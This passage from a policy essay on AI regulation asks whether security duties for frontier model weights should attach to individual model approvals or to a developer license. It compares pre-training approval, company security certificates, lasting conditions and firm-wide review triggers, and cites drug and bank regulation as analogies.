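Lawmakers can repair these weaknesses in several ways, but some of them turn the model approval into a developer license. One test is whether the duty would end if the developer canceled the model and deleted its weights, as a duty under a model approval would. If the company would still have to comply, the approval is in effect a developer license.

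Moving the decision to January would close the gap before September, because the developer could not create the first checkpoint until its security was ready. Carpenter and Ezell explain that AI may need this earlier approval, though drugs do not, because people can steal unreleased weights, while there is little risk that anyone will take and use an unreleased drug. They therefore ask whether regulators should require approval for large training runs, certain later modifications, or the operation of data centers where developers train and store models. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training when security has not kept pace.

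Requiring approval before training would also cover internal models and companies with no product, if their training runs are large enough. Companies would struggle to hide such runs because the firms that supply the computing power could notice them.

The main drawback, as with Amodei's proposal, is that the regulator would have to act on a forecast. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that developers can estimate training compute in advance but generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it. The regulator could, for example, start by requiring SL3 and raise the level if tests during training showed more dangerous capabilities than expected, but the company might then need months to meet the new requirement. This fix also would not protect weights that the company already has.

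This is still a model approval under the cancellation test, because a developer that abandons the run and deletes its checkpoints has no further duties under it. But the regulator would have no model to examine in January and would mostly be inspecting the company. If it approved the data center instead of the run, it would be issuing a site license.

### A security certificate for the company

The regulator could inspect the company's security separately and issue a certificate, much as the FDA can rely on recent evidence about a factory, instead of examining security in every application. An application for a model that needed SL3 would then cite a certificate for SL3 or higher. Model testers could concentrate on the model while security specialists inspected the company. This would also take some pressure off a testing agency that has to keep up with every release.

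A yearly certificate, like a yearly audit, can go out of date soon after the inspectors leave, and the company could keep using it to launch models. Bank supervision is much more continuous. Carpenter and Ezell report that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators on each institution every quarter. An AI regulator would need far fewer people because there are about five frontier labs.

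Anthropic's framework would require developers to certify every year that they comply with their own safety frameworks, with penalties for material misrepresentation. Certification costs less than an inspection, but it has the same weakness as SB 53, because a company that promises little can truthfully certify that it complies.

A government certificate that a company must hold before it can sell any model is a license for the developer, whatever the law calls it. Canceling one model's approval would not affect it. But it would leave a large gap, because a company that never applies for a model approval would never need the certificate.

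### Conditions that outlast the approval

The regulator could make its security conditions last until the developer deletes the weights, even if the approval expires or the developer gives it up. In the example above, this would also cover the two years of storage, raising the covered period from 12 to 36 of the 42 months. The six months before approval would stay uncovered.

Drug regulation gives some reason to doubt promises that companies make to get approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments (31%) and had submitted eight for review. Security duties may be easier to enforce, since an inspector can check compliance on any day, whereas a clinical study can stall if too few patients enroll. But once a model is off the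 market, the regulator can no longer threaten to remove it, so it needs fines or court orders to enforce these conditions.

This repair can leave the rule tied to one model or turn it, in practice, into a duty of the firm. A condition to keep one retired model encrypted, under its own key, is still part of a model approval and ends when the developer deletes the file. A condition to run a vetting program for everyone who could reach the weights would seldom end, because a successful developer will nearly always hold the weights of at least one model that the regulator once approved. It would work much like the laws that apply to any company that "has trained" a large model.

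### One breach that reopens every approval

A lapse in a shared system endangers all the company's models, so the regulator could treat it as a reason to review all their approvals. A review is milder than a withdrawal because the models could stay on sale while the regulator investigates. The regulator could then add conditions, impose a deadline or stop new launches. The threat of a review would therefore be more believable than the threat of an immediate shutdown.

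The trigger would have to be narrow. It would cover an unvetted administrator with access to five models, who puts all five at risk, but not a prompting trick that works on only one model, which is little evidence about the others. A broad trigger would create the danger Londono describes, because any small fault could give an official power over a company's whole business. It would also encourage companies to conceal breaches.

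Reopening approvals protects unreleased and retired models only if the regulator uses the review to demand repairs to the shared systems. It has no effect on a company that has no approvals. Although the law would still list the approvals separately, they would all depend on the same inspection of the company's staff vetting. Approvals that are kept or lost together because of what the company does amount to one license for the developer.

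### Combining the repairs

The table shows how much each repair would cover if lawmakers adopted it alone.

| Repair | Checkpoints before release | Model used only internally | Retired model in storage | Company with no product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | Yes | Yes, if the run is large enough | Only if the conditions continue after sale | Yes, for large new runs |
| Security certificate | If the company already needs one | If the company sells another model | If the company sells another model | No |
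| Conditions that outlast approval | If an earlier approval has a firm-wide condition | If an earlier approval has a firm-wide condition | Yes | No |
| Reopening every approval | Only through repairs to shared systems | Only through repairs to shared systems | Only through repairs to shared systems | No |

Two requirements together would cover nearly every case, though neither would alone. A law could forbid any company to start a large training run without a valid security certificate, and require the company to keep that certificate until it has deleted the weights of every model above the threshold. The law would need a separate clause for weights that predate it, and it would still not cover small but dangerous models.

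This combination is a developer license triggered by a training run. Under model approval, regulators would still test each model, decide which security level it needs, and block its release if the company is certified only for a lower level. This would keep the main advantage of approval conditions, which is that they match protection to danger.

The term a statute uses for what it regulates matters in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that US courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In 2011, a court let the Energy Department count motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors" because the law was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. The same rule would be harder to defend today. An agency with the power to approve "models" could face a similar lawsuit if it required background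 checks on every administrator, including those who never work with the model in question. To avoid this, Congress would have to expressly authorize firm-wide conditions, and it could just as easily put the duty on the developer.

Congress could also weaken existing duties by accident. The Senate draft that Stan described would override state AI laws. If courts decided that the draft's duty of care did not include staff vetting, developers might no longer have to follow the state laws that now make them document how they secure their weights.
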